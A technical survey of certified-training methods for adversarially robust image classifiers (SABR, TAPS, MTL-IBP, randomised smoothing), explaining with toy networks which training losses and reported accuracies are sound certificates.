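On Network A with λ = 0.25, the attack ends at x = 1. Step 3 then moves the centre to 0.75, so the small box is [0.5, 1]. ReLU(−x) is zero throughout this box, so the margin bound is 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. This gives a loss of 0.474, which equals the exact worst-case loss.

When the small box replaces the full one, the computed loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The IBP bounds are sound for the small box, but the worst input may lie outside it. On Network B, the same attack leads to the same small box and the same loss of 0.474, which is less than half the true worst-case loss. A sound upper bound this low would certify the input, but the network misclassifies x = −1.

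De Palma and colleagues note that, for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR also multiplies the intermediate bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU. This step is unsound too, because the result is then not guaranteed to bound the loss even inside the small box.

Small boxes help because interval errors grow quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the box, but the effect of a ReLU does. If a neuron's interval is centred at −1 with a radius of 0.5, it stays below zero, and the ReLU reduces it to a single point. With a radius of 2, the interval is [−3, 1], and the output has a radius of 0.5. Negative centres are common because trained networks have more inactive than active neurons. Müller and colleagues prove that if negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same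 size, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius.

The smaller box also weakens the regularisation. Mao and colleagues varied λ in their work on propagation tightness and found that the tightness of the trained network depends mainly on λε, the radius of the box that IBP propagates, and much less on ε.

### COLT: bounding the first layers and attacking the rest

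Balunović and Vechev's COLT (2020) keeps the full input box but bounds only the first k layers. This gives a region Z that contains every output those layers can produce. COLT then attacks the remaining layers from inside Z and trains them on the point it finds:

L_COLT = max over z in Z of L(g(z), y), as estimated by the attack

Here g stands for the remaining layers. Training begins with k = 0, which is ordinary adversarial training, and moves the split through the network in stages.

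This loss would be a sound upper bound if the attack always found the maximum, because Z contains every value that the real network can reach. But the attack may stop short of the maximum, so the loss that COLT trains on is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

For Z, COLT uses zonotopes, as the DeepZ relaxation does. Like the linear relaxation of Network A, a zonotope preserves the constraint that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to at most 1. With the split after the ReLUs, the attack therefore finds a smallest margin of 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474.

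COLT's weakness is that it can't train the two parts of the network together. The gradient stops at the attacked point z, so the layers before the split stay fixed, and no stage trains them to produce tight bounds. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that a four-layer network takes almost two days to train. Certifying the trained network then requires a computationally intensive exact verifier, because simpler bounds are too loose.

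COLT uses several regularisation terms to control the looseness of Z, and their weights have to be tuned. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), by Fan and Li, argues that training against attacks alone doesn't guarantee a tighter region, because when the region is loose, strong attack points are easy to find and lie far from its boundary. Their method, AdvIBP, explicitly includes the IBP loss.

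### TAPS

TAPS, from Mao, Müller and colleagues' paper, has the same division as COLT but trains both parts together. Its steps are:

1. Split the network into a feature extractor (the first layers) and a classifier (the rest).
2. Run IBP through the extractor to get a box for its outputs.
3. For each wrong class i, run a PGD attack inside this box to find the point where the classifier's margin against i is smallest.
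4. Put these smallest margins, aᵢ, into cross-entropy.

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(−aᵢ))

IBP makes the estimate too high and the attack makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel. As in COLT, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound because of the attack, in step 3.

TAPS can avoid only the interval errors that would arise after the split, as Network A shows. With the split after the ReLUs, IBP lets both ReLU outputs range over [0, 1] independently. The attack finds a margin of −0.5 at the corner where both equal 1, a point that no real input produces. The TAPS loss is therefore 0.974, the same as with IBP.

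Step 3 needs separate attacks because the highest cross-entropy does not always occur at a misclassified point. Suppose there are two wrong classes and the attack can reach three points, with margins (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, 3) and (3, −0.1). The classifier gets only the second and third points wrong, but their loss is 0.77, compared with 1.03 for the first. A single attack on cross-entropy would therefore choose the first point and miss both errors. Separate attacks find a margin of −0.1 for each class, which raises the TAPS loss to 1.17.

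On MNIST at radius 0.3, separate attacks gave higher certified accuracy than a single attack at each of the three splits compared. Training with a single attack collapsed when the classifier had only one ReLU layer. The strength of the attack mattered less, with one step giving 93.36% certified accuracy and twenty giving 93.62%.

#### The gradient connector

To train the extractor, one has to know how the attacked point would move if the extractor's box changed. A search procedure has no well-defined derivative of this kind, so Mao and colleagues supply a substitute, which they call the gradient connector. For one neuron with lower limit l, upper limit u and attacked value z, it sets

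∂z/∂l = max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (c(u − l)))

and uses the mirror image for u. It also assumes that the limits of one neuron don't affect the attacked value of another. Apart from the choice of starting point, this is exactly true of a one-step attack.

The constant c determines how close z must be to a limit before that limit receives a gradient. The default is 0.5. Take l = 0 and u = 1:

- If the attack ends at z = 0, the derivative is 1 for the lower limit and 0 for the upper one. Gradient descent then tries to raise the lower limit, which removes the worst point from the box.
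- At z = 0.2, the derivatives are 0.6 and 0.
- At z = 0.5, both are 0, so this neuron passes no gradient back to the extractor.

With c = 0, the connector passes on a gradient only if z lies exactly on a limit, so many neurons receive none. A tiny change to the box can also switch the derivative from 0 to 1. With c = 1, the upper limit has a derivative of 0.2 even at z = 0.2, which is close to the lower limit. In the experiments, c = 0.5 gave the highest share of inputs on which the classifier withstood every attack inside the box.

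#### The IBP factor and the split

Training on L_TAPS alone produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, such a network had an adversarial accuracy of 94.5% but a certified accuracy of 17.5%. The verifier took an average of 817 seconds per image and checked only part of the test set in two days.

Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. The product is small if either factor is small, so training puts little pressure on inputs for which one of them is already low. A weight w determines how much the TAPS factor contributes to the gradient, which is proportional to

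w · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP

At the default of w = 5, certified accuracy was 93.62%, compared with 93.15% for IBP alone. At w = 20 it dropped to 82.67%, although this network was tested on only part of the test set. The product is no longer an estimate of the worst-case loss, even if L_TAPS is a very good estimate.

The other tuning parameter is the number of ReLU layers in the classifier, where zero means ordinary IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 56.14% with no ReLU layers to 61.56% with five. Over the same range, the share of images that IBP alone could certify fell from 53.54% to 24.36%, so the improvement depended on using a branch-and-bound verifier.

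At 8/255, a classifier with a single ReLU layer worked best. Mao and colleagues also tested the network trained this way with the larger classifiers that other networks had been trained for, and it still had the lowest error under attack. This suggests the larger classifiers made the training problem too hard to optimise.

### STAPS

SABR has to use one value of λ for the whole network. Because interval errors grow exponentially with depth, a box small enough for the later layers may regularise the early ones too little. TAPS reduces the regularisation only in the later layers.

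STAPS combines TAPS and SABR. It finds a small box with SABR's attack, propagates that box through the extractor with IBP, and then runs TAPS's separate attacks on the classifier. It also replaces the IBP factor in the training loss with the SABR loss. Its tuning parameters are λ, the split between extractor and classifier, and the weight w. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues leave one ReLU layer in the classifier and choose λ = 0.1 at radius 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255.

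The STAPS estimate may not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because STAPS leaves out most of the input box and its attack on the classifier may miss the worst point in the small box that remains. On Network A with λ = 0.25, ReLU(−x) is zero throughout the small box [0.5, 1], and the STAPS estimate is 0.474, compared with 0.974 for TAPS.

### IBP-R: adversarial training with a penalty

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, use IBP bounds in a different way. Their method, IBP-R, trains on attacked points and adds a penalty for features of the network that make verification difficult. In outline, the loss is

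L_IBP-R = L(f(x_adv), y) + η · A

where A measures the looseness of the relaxations that the verifier will use later, and η is a tuning parameter. For a neuron with limits l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU and the straight line joining its end points enclose a triangle of area ½|l|u. If the neuron can't change state, the area is zero. Reducing these areas makes the relaxations tighter and leaves branch and bound less to do.

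Once the attacked point replaces the whole box, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The penalty doesn't restore this guarantee, because an area has no fixed relation to how much loss the attack missed. On Network B, each ReLU has a triangle of area ½, so A = 1. If the attack goes right, the total is 0.474 + η, which is below the true worst-case loss whenever η is less than 0.5.

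IBP-R also attacks a larger region than the one it aims to certify. On CIFAR-10, the attack radius is 4.2/255 for a target radius of 2/255. An attack on Network A with a radius 2.1 times as large would reach x = 2.1, where the margin is −0.6 and the loss is 1.037, higher than the IBP bound of 0.974 for the original box. An estimate that uses an enlarged attack can therefore be too high as well as too low, and the true worst-case loss may no longer lie between the attack loss and the IBP loss.

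### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

The methods so far apply the attack and the bounds to different regions or layers. De Palma and colleagues' paper on expressive losses shows that one can also compute both for the whole network and average them, using a weight α between 0 and 1. Let aᵢ be the margin against class i at the attacked point and bᵢ its IBP lower bound, and let L_adv and L_IBP be the corresponding cross-entropy losses.

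CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins before computing the loss:

L_CC = log(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α)aᵢ + αbᵢ]))

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts the weights into the exponents:

L_Exp = L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

A training step therefore needs an attack, an IBP pass and one of these formulas. On most datasets, the attack is a single gradient step from a random starting point. The weight α stays constant while the perturbation radius rises to its target.

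L_IBP is a sound upper bound, but mixing loses this guarantee because any α below 1 moves the result towards L_adv, which may be too low. On Network B with α = 0.1 and the attack that goes right, MTL-IBP gives 0.597, CC-IBP 0.554 and Exp-IBP 0.539, all below the true worst-case loss of 0.974. If the attack had found x = −1, L_adv would have been 0.974, and none of the mixtures would have fallen below it.

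De Palma and colleagues prove that, for the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss. The differences can be large when the attack on an input fails by a wide margin but the IBP bounds are poor. Suppose there is one wrong class, with a margin of 8 under attack and an IBP bound of −5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes these to 6.7, which gives a loss of about 0.001. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.50, almost all of it from the IBP term. Training with MTL-IBP therefore continues to improve the bounds on this input, while training with CC-IBP has nearly stopped doing so.

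This helps explain why the best weights differ. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues use α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP is especially sensitive to α at this radius, and only values close to 0.1 work well. At 8/255, they use 0.5 for all three. They observe that larger weights help at larger radii, where branch and bound is less effective and the network has to be easier to verify.

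The attack is particularly important at small radii. When De Palma and colleagues replaced x_adv with the unmodified input, the certified accuracy of CC-IBP at 2/255 fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they had raised α to make verification easier. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell by only about two points.

The result depends on more than the loss formula. Fan and Li had earlier tried a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP with α = 0.5, as a baseline within a stage-wise procedure like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 26.22% of the images for their network and 34.61% for De Palma and colleagues' version. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's stage-wise training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regularisation. More recently, De Palma has added distillation to CC-IBP, which also trains the network to match the internal features of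 an adversarially trained network.

### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets the following conditions:

- L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_IBP for every α from 0 to 1.
- L_α changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.
- L_α equals L_adv at α = 0 and L_IBP at α = 1.

(The definition allows bounds from any incomplete verifier in place of IBP.)

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP satisfy these conditions when the attack and the bounds use the same box. SABR also satisfies them, with λ in the role of α. Its small box is just the attacked point at λ = 0 and the full box at λ = 1. As λ grows, each box contains the smaller ones, so the IBP margin bounds never increase and the loss never decreases.

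The table gives the losses on Network A. The exact worst-case loss is 0.474 throughout.

| Loss | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| CC-IBP | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.576 | 0.693 | 0.826 | 0.974 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.599 | 0.724 | 0.849 | 0.974 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.568 | 0.680 | 0.814 | 0.974 |

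SABR stays exact up to α = 0.5 because its small box doesn't cross x = 0 until then. The mixtures use the IBP bound for the full box, so they exceed the true loss for any α above zero. With α = 0.1, for example, MTL-IBP gives 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.974 = 0.524.

De Palma and colleagues hypothesise that this adjustable range is the main reason recent methods succeed, and that the particular formula matters less. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP did about equally well on CIFAR-10 after the same kind of tuning. This fits the hypothesis, but the experiment compares expressive losses only with one another. The non-expressive methods in the literature also differ in architecture, initialisation and amount of tuning, so comparisons with them can't isolate the effect of expressiveness.

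### Does a closer estimate train a better network?

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR as a closer approximation of the worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues describe precise approximation as central to certified training, and they measured the precision of TAPS directly on a small convolutional network trained with it on MNIST. They computed the exact worst-case loss for the test images with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents the state of each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. The loss in this experiment was the negative of the smallest margin.

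They then compared the exact values with estimates from IBP, SABR with λ = 0.4, TAPS and a PGD attack. SABR's mean error was about 6 times smaller than IBP's, and TAPS's was about 5 times smaller than SABR's. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance. Among small networks trained with IBP, SABR and TAPS, those trained with more precise estimates also had higher certified and natural accuracy.

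This is good evidence that TAPS's estimates are closer on small networks, because the reference values are exact and Mao and colleagues found the same pattern on networks trained with other methods. But the mean error is weak evidence about SABR in general. SABR's estimate is never too high at λ = 0, never too low at λ = 1, and changes continuously in between, so some value of λ must give a mean error of zero. The "5 times" figure therefore applies only to λ = 0.4, and comparing the variances is more informative.

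The experiment also can't show that precision caused the better accuracy. The three methods differ in other ways, and TAPS trains on the product of its estimate and the IBP loss, while the experiment measured the error of the estimate alone. When Mao and colleagues trained on only the estimate, certified accuracy was 17.5%.

De Palma and colleagues examined the question one family of losses at a time. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and validated on the rest, using five values of α for each of CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. Computing the exact worst-case loss was infeasible for networks of this size, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin on 100 images and used the resulting upper bound on the loss instead.

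For each family, they picked the α whose training loss was closest to this substitute and the α with the lowest sum of the ordinary loss and the substitute. They then retrained with each value on all the training images. The table shows natural and certified accuracy on the test set.

| Radius | Loss | Lowest sum of losses | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | α = 0.01: 79.95%, 63.70% | α = 0.003: 81.93%, 61.12% |
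| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.007: 79.26%, 63.33% | α = 0.003: 79.86%, 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | α = 0.01: 79.69%, 63.33% | α = 0.003: 81.48%, 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | α = 0.5: 53.62%, 35.11% | α = 0.7: 51.45%, 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% | α = 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% |
| 8/255 | SABR | α = 0.4: 57.23%, 33.47% | α = 0.7: 51.95%, 35.01% |

At 2/255, the closest estimate gave certified accuracy 0.9 to 3.3 points lower in all three families. The values of α that gave higher accuracy overestimated the substitute. Since the substitute is never below the true loss, they overestimated the true loss by at least as much. The short running time of branch and bound therefore can't explain this result.

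The results at 8/255 are harder to interpret. The better values of α gave estimates below the substitute, but the true loss may also be below it, so these estimates may have been closer to the true loss than they appear. For CC-IBP and SABR, the estimate closest to the substitute gave higher certified accuracy. It counts as worse only because De Palma and colleagues rank the networks by the sum of certified and natural accuracy, and natural accuracy fell by more than certified accuracy rose.

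Some of the differences are also small. When De Palma and colleagues repeated the training of one CC-IBP network at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for natural accuracy and 0.29 for certified accuracy. The two MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 differ by 0.3 points in the sum, which could be due to chance. The SABR networks at that radius differ by 1.5 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

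The SABR result at 2/255 also casts doubt on the original explanation of why SABR works, because the small box doesn't seem to need to contain the worst permitted input. For these networks, De Palma and colleagues computed the SABR loss over a larger radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the box they wanted to certify. But with α = 0.01, accuracy was slightly higher than Müller and colleagues had reported.

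The two sets of results are compatible. IBP's errors are so large that removing most of them improves training, but the best training loss may still contain some error. The worst-case loss measures only how robust a network is, and a robust network can still have too many unstable neurons for a verifier to finish checking it. Weighting the IBP loss more heavily overestimates the worst case but also makes the network easier to verify. The best weight depends on the verifier that will check the finished network, so De Palma and colleagues expect weaker verifiers to need a larger α.

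## Which reported numbers are certificates

A paper on certified training may report a loss, an accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy for the same network, and only some of these prove anything. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. What computed the figure? It may come from an attack, a bound, a mixture of the two or a count over random samples.
2. Which inputs does it cover? This concerns both the part of the box examined around each test input and the choice of test inputs.
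3. On which side of the true value can the error fall? A figure supports a claim of robustness only if every possible error makes the network look less robust than it is.

Whether a reported number needs to be a lower or an upper bound depends on the claim it supports. If an attack breaks 30% of the test images, at least 30% are vulnerable, regardless of any verifier's result.

The table lists the answers to these questions for the commonly reported numbers. "TAPS accuracy" is the share of inputs that pass the estimate TAPS uses in training. Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input.

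| Figure | Computed by | Covers | Possible error | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound training loss | bounds such as IBP | the whole box | too pessimistic | an upper limit on the worst-case loss, for the current weights |
| Unsound training loss | attack and bounds | varies by method | either way | nothing about the whole box |
| TAPS accuracy | attack inside an IBP box | points inside that box | either way | nothing about the whole box |
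| Adversarial accuracy | attack | the points it tries | too optimistic | an upper limit on true robust accuracy |
| Certified accuracy | sound verifier | the whole box | too pessimistic | a lower limit on true robust accuracy |
| Certified accuracy with smoothing | random samples and a formula | a ball around the input | too pessimistic, except with probability α | a lower limit for the smoothed classifier, with that failure probability |

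De Palma and colleagues quote two figures for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, that show why all three questions matter. One network has 57.70% accuracy under attack at radius 4/255, and another has 9.54% certified accuracy at radius 1/255 on a version with smaller images. Because the networks, radii and image sizes differ, the two figures together don't give a lower and an upper bound on either network's true robust accuracy.

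### A network that passes without being robust

Network C has the margin

m(x) = 1 − 0.5 ReLU(x) − 1.2 ReLU(−x)

The original input is again x = 0 and the box is [−1, 1]. The margin is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at x = 1 and −0.2 at x = −1. The network misclassifies every x below about −0.83, or 8% of the box, so it is not robust.

A PGD attack that starts at x = 0.1 moves right, because the margin falls in that direction, and ends at x = 1 with a margin of 0.5. SABR with λ = 0.25 then uses the small box [0.5, 1], which is centered as close to the attacked point as the full box allows. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin in this small box, so the input passes the training estimate.

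The SABR bound certifies the input x = 0.75 at radius 0.25, but it doesn't cover x = −1. CC-IBP with α = 0.1 also gives a positive value, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 0.38, but this mixture doesn't bound the margin over any particular set of inputs.

IBP on the full box gives 1 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so it correctly produces no certificate. As with Network A, the lack of a certificate alone would not show whether the network is robust, but the counterexample at x = −1 shows that it is not.

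### Would more restarts have found the error?

A single attack is arguably a poor test. On Network C, an attack from any negative starting point ends at x = −1 and finds the error. Ten attacks from random starting points would all miss it only about once in 1,024 trials.

But this calculation relies on knowing the shape of the margin. If a share p of starting points leads the attack to an error, k independent attacks all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = ½ this shrinks quickly as k grows, but for p = one in a million, a thousand attacks all miss with probability 99.9%. For a trained image classifier, nobody knows p in advance. A thousand failed attacks show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below 0.3%, whereas a certificate has to rule out even a single bad input.

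Testing individual points can contribute to a proof if a sound argument covers the inputs between them. The margin of Network A never changes by more than x does. It is 0.83, 1.5 and 0.83 at x = −⅔, 0 and ⅔, and every input in [−1, 1] lies within ⅓ of one of these points, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in that interval. The proof depends on the limit on the margin's slope, called a Lipschitz bound. De Palma lists such bounds as another way to certify networks. A grid is infeasible for images, though, because three values for each of 3,072 coordinates would give 3³⁰⁷² points.

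### Certificates with a failure probability

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee from random samples by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the original network chooses most often after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above ½, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

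R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, move the input by a distance d. The noisy copies move with it, and more of them may land where the network chooses another class. In the worst case, all such points lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The probability of the original class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ at d = R. No other arrangement makes it fall further.

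The exact value of p is usually unknown. The procedure in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimates it as follows:

1. Draw some noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent class.
2. Draw a fresh set of n copies and count how many get this class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
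4. If this bound is above ½, use it in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because a class may have been the most common in the first set partly by luck. If the classifier assigns the chosen class to all n copies in the second set, the usual bound (Clopper–Pearson) is α^(1/n).

The version of Network A with a narrow spike misclassifies x = 0.61. With σ = 0.5, about 0.7% of noisy copies of x = 0 get the wrong class. If 993 of 1,000 copies get the right one, the lower bound on p at α = 0.001 is about 0.980, which gives a radius of about 1.03. The smoothed classifier therefore has a certificate for all of [−1, 1], even though the underlying network is wrong at 0.61. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a system has to use that classifier to benefit from it. Müller and colleagues put the resulting increase in running time at about a factor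 of 100.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise also differs in the region it certifies, which is a Euclidean ball rather than the ℓ∞ box used elsewhere in this literature. The ball needs a radius of 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.43, to contain the whole box of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image.

The failure probability applies to each run of the procedure. At α = 0.001, running it on 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. A paper that reports certified accuracy from smoothing should therefore state α and whether it applies to each image or to the whole test set.

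A smaller α reduces the radius or requires more samples. With 100,000 copies that all agree, α = 0.001 allows a radius of 3.81σ. Lowering α to 10⁻⁷ reduces the radius to 3.60σ but limits the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 images to at most 0.001. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a three-way trade-off between α, the probability of wrongly denying robustness, and the number of samples. It proposes choosing the number of samples adaptively with confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often they are checked. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound and stopping once it looks good would raise the probability of a false certificate above α.

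The same caution applies when the formula itself is exact. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, smooth networks that predict a number instead of a class. One of their results guarantees that the smoothed prediction moves by less than a tolerance t within the radius

R = σ √(log(1 + t²/C))

where C is an upper bound on the variance of the network's output under the noise. Given a true C, the guarantee is deterministic. In practice C comes from samples, and an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. With σ = 0.5 and t = 1, for example, C = 1 gives a radius of 0.42, but if the variance is really 4, the formula supports only 0.24. The algorithm therefore takes a failure probability as one of its inputs.

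### Training losses and TAPS accuracy

The verifiers considered so far have no such failure probability, and neither do sound training losses. An average sound loss also gives a lower bound on the share of robust inputs, because cross-entropy is never negative and any input whose sound loss is below log 2 is certified. If the average IBP loss over a set of inputs is 0.3, at most 0.3/0.693, or 43.3%, of them can have a loss of log 2 or more. At least 56.7% are therefore certified, for the weights and inputs used to compute the loss.

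This argument fails for an unsound loss. On Network C with the attack that goes right, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.537, which is below log 2 even though the network is not robust.

Comparing training losses between methods can also mislead, because the losses may cover different regions. Müller and colleagues compared an IBP-trained network with one trained by SABR at λ = 0.05. The SABR network's loss was much lower when each network was measured with its own training loss, but much higher when both were measured with IBP on the full box. Neither comparison shows which network is more robust, because the first uses different regions and the second uses a bound that is especially loose on the SABR network.

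TAPS accuracy is a percentage, so it is easy to mistake for certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues define it as the share of inputs for which the classifier part of the network correctly classifies every attacked point inside the IBP box. They reasonably use it to judge how well training fits its own objective, but it can overestimate or underestimate robust accuracy.

Suppose TAPS splits Network C after its first linear layer, which outputs x and −x. IBP bounds each output independently by [−1, 1]. An attack that starts at (0.1, −0.1) raises the first output to 1 but leaves the second unchanged, because a ReLU with a negative input has zero slope. The resulting margin is 0.5, so the input passes even though the network is not robust.

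On network A, TAPS can make the opposite error. It can find a margin of −0.5 at a point that no real input produces, so the input fails even though the network is robust. Over a test set, the two kinds of error may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

### What "unsound" describes

The certified accuracies published for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are sound, because only the training losses of these methods are unsound. The certificates come from running a sound verifier on the finished network, and its proofs don't depend on how the weights were trained.

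Müller and colleagues certified their SABR networks with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, and Mao and colleagues used it for TAPS. De Palma and colleagues certified MTL-IBP with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original papers reported certified accuracies of 62.84% for SABR, 61.56% for TAPS and 63.24% for MTL-IBP. These figures include only images that were certified, so they are lower bounds on true robust accuracy, assuming the verifiers have no bugs or rounding errors that matter.

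The same holds for networks trained with a sound loss. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB on networks trained with IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, so IBP's 55.99% is no more certain than MTL-IBP's 64.41%.

It would be an error to report as certified accuracy the share of test inputs that pass the training estimate. When the attack starts from x = 0.1, SABR's estimate would count Network C's input as certified, although the network misclassifies part of the box.

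The choice of verifier also affects these figures. Müller and colleagues trained networks with different values of λ and checked each on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with IBP, DeepPoly (a linear relaxation) and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, the three verifiers gave similar results. As λ fell, IBP soon certified far fewer images, even though training had used IBP on the small boxes. MN-BaB certified more at first, then fewer once λ became very small.

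### Why the teacher's 1.2% does not show that it is fragile

De Palma's work on distillation directly compares adversarial and certified training. The teacher is a network trained only on PGD attacks. The student has the same architecture and trains with CC-IBP while also learning to match the teacher's internal features. De Palma measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and certified accuracy with OVAL, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. Because verifying the teachers takes a lot of computation, the certified figures cover only the first 500 test images. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are datasets of 64 × 64 photographs with 200 and 1,000 classes, respectively.

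| Dataset and radius | Network | Natural | AutoAttack | Certified (first 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
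| | student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified six of the first 500 images for the teacher and 322 for the student. But an image without a certificate may still be robust. AutoAttack found errors on 26.74% of the test images for the teacher, including the 11.77% that the teacher misclassifies without any perturbation. If the first 500 images are typical, about 72% of the test images have neither a known error nor a certificate for the teacher.

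The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the student's is between about 64% and 71%. The teacher may be slightly more robust than the student or much less robust, and the certified figures don't show which. They do show that the student is far easier to verify, and they guarantee a higher minimum robust accuracy for it.

One reason adversarially trained networks are hard to verify is that many of their neurons might change state within the box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues used IBP bounds to count these neurons and found that they made up 65.5% of a PGD-trained network, compared with 3.67% of a SABR-trained one and 1.18% of an IBP-trained one. Tighter bounds would remove some neurons from the count, but a verifier may have to split on many of the rest, and it can run out of time even if every permitted input is classified correctly.

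The verifier's settings also matter. For the TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 teachers, De Palma used looser bounds at the start of branch and bound because they worked better on adversarially trained networks. A better verifier could raise the CIFAR-10 teacher's 1.2% without changing the network. Showing that the teacher is fragile would require actual counterexamples, which would lower the 73.26%.

Certified accuracy can't exceed adversarial accuracy when both are measured on the same images. The TinyImageNet student has 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the first figure covers only the first 500 images, while the second covers the full evaluation set. On the full set, its certified accuracy is 27.88%. On ImageNet64, the first 500 images instead understate certified accuracy, giving 5.6% compared with 13.96% on the full set. The CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 has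 almost the same certified accuracy on both sets, 64.4% on the first 500 images and 64.60% on the full set.

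## Certifying the network after training

Certified accuracy counts the images for which a verifier completed a proof, so it depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. *CTBENCH* and De Palma's work on distillation follow much the same procedure. Fast checks come first, and branch and bound, the slow part, runs only on the images that remain open:

1. Freeze the network. Save the final weights, the batch normalisation statistics and the rule for scaling pixel values, and change nothing afterwards.
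2. Classify the unmodified test image. If the network gets it wrong, stop, because the box contains the original image and therefore an error.
3. Run an adversarial attack. If it finds an error in the box, stop.
4. Compute IBP bounds on the margins. If all are positive, the image has its certificate.
5. If not, try linear bounds such as CROWN or CROWN-IBP.
6. Run branch and bound on whatever is left, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or reaches the time limit.

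Steps 3 to 5 can come in any order, because no sound bound can certify an image on which an attack has found an error. Mao and colleagues run IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. De Palma tries IBP, CROWN and a PGD attack before passing the remaining images to OVAL.

Step 1 requires some care with batch normalisation. During training, the running averages of the statistics lag behind the changing weights, so *CTBENCH* recomputes the statistics on the training set before testing. De Palma keeps the running averages, which come almost entirely from attacked images. Either choice is valid as long as the verified and released networks use the same statistics.

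Scaling the pixel values also scales the radius. Both groups divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 in the image becomes 8/255 at the network's input. A verifier that used 2/255 there would cover only a quarter of the intended radius.

An image also has one margin for each wrong class, and the verifier must prove that all of them are positive. De Palma's setup does this in a single run by adding ReLUs that compute the smallest margin, using min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). This adds many neurons on TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet64 (1,000 classes), so on those datasets De Palma leaves out every margin that IBP or CROWN has already shown to be positive.

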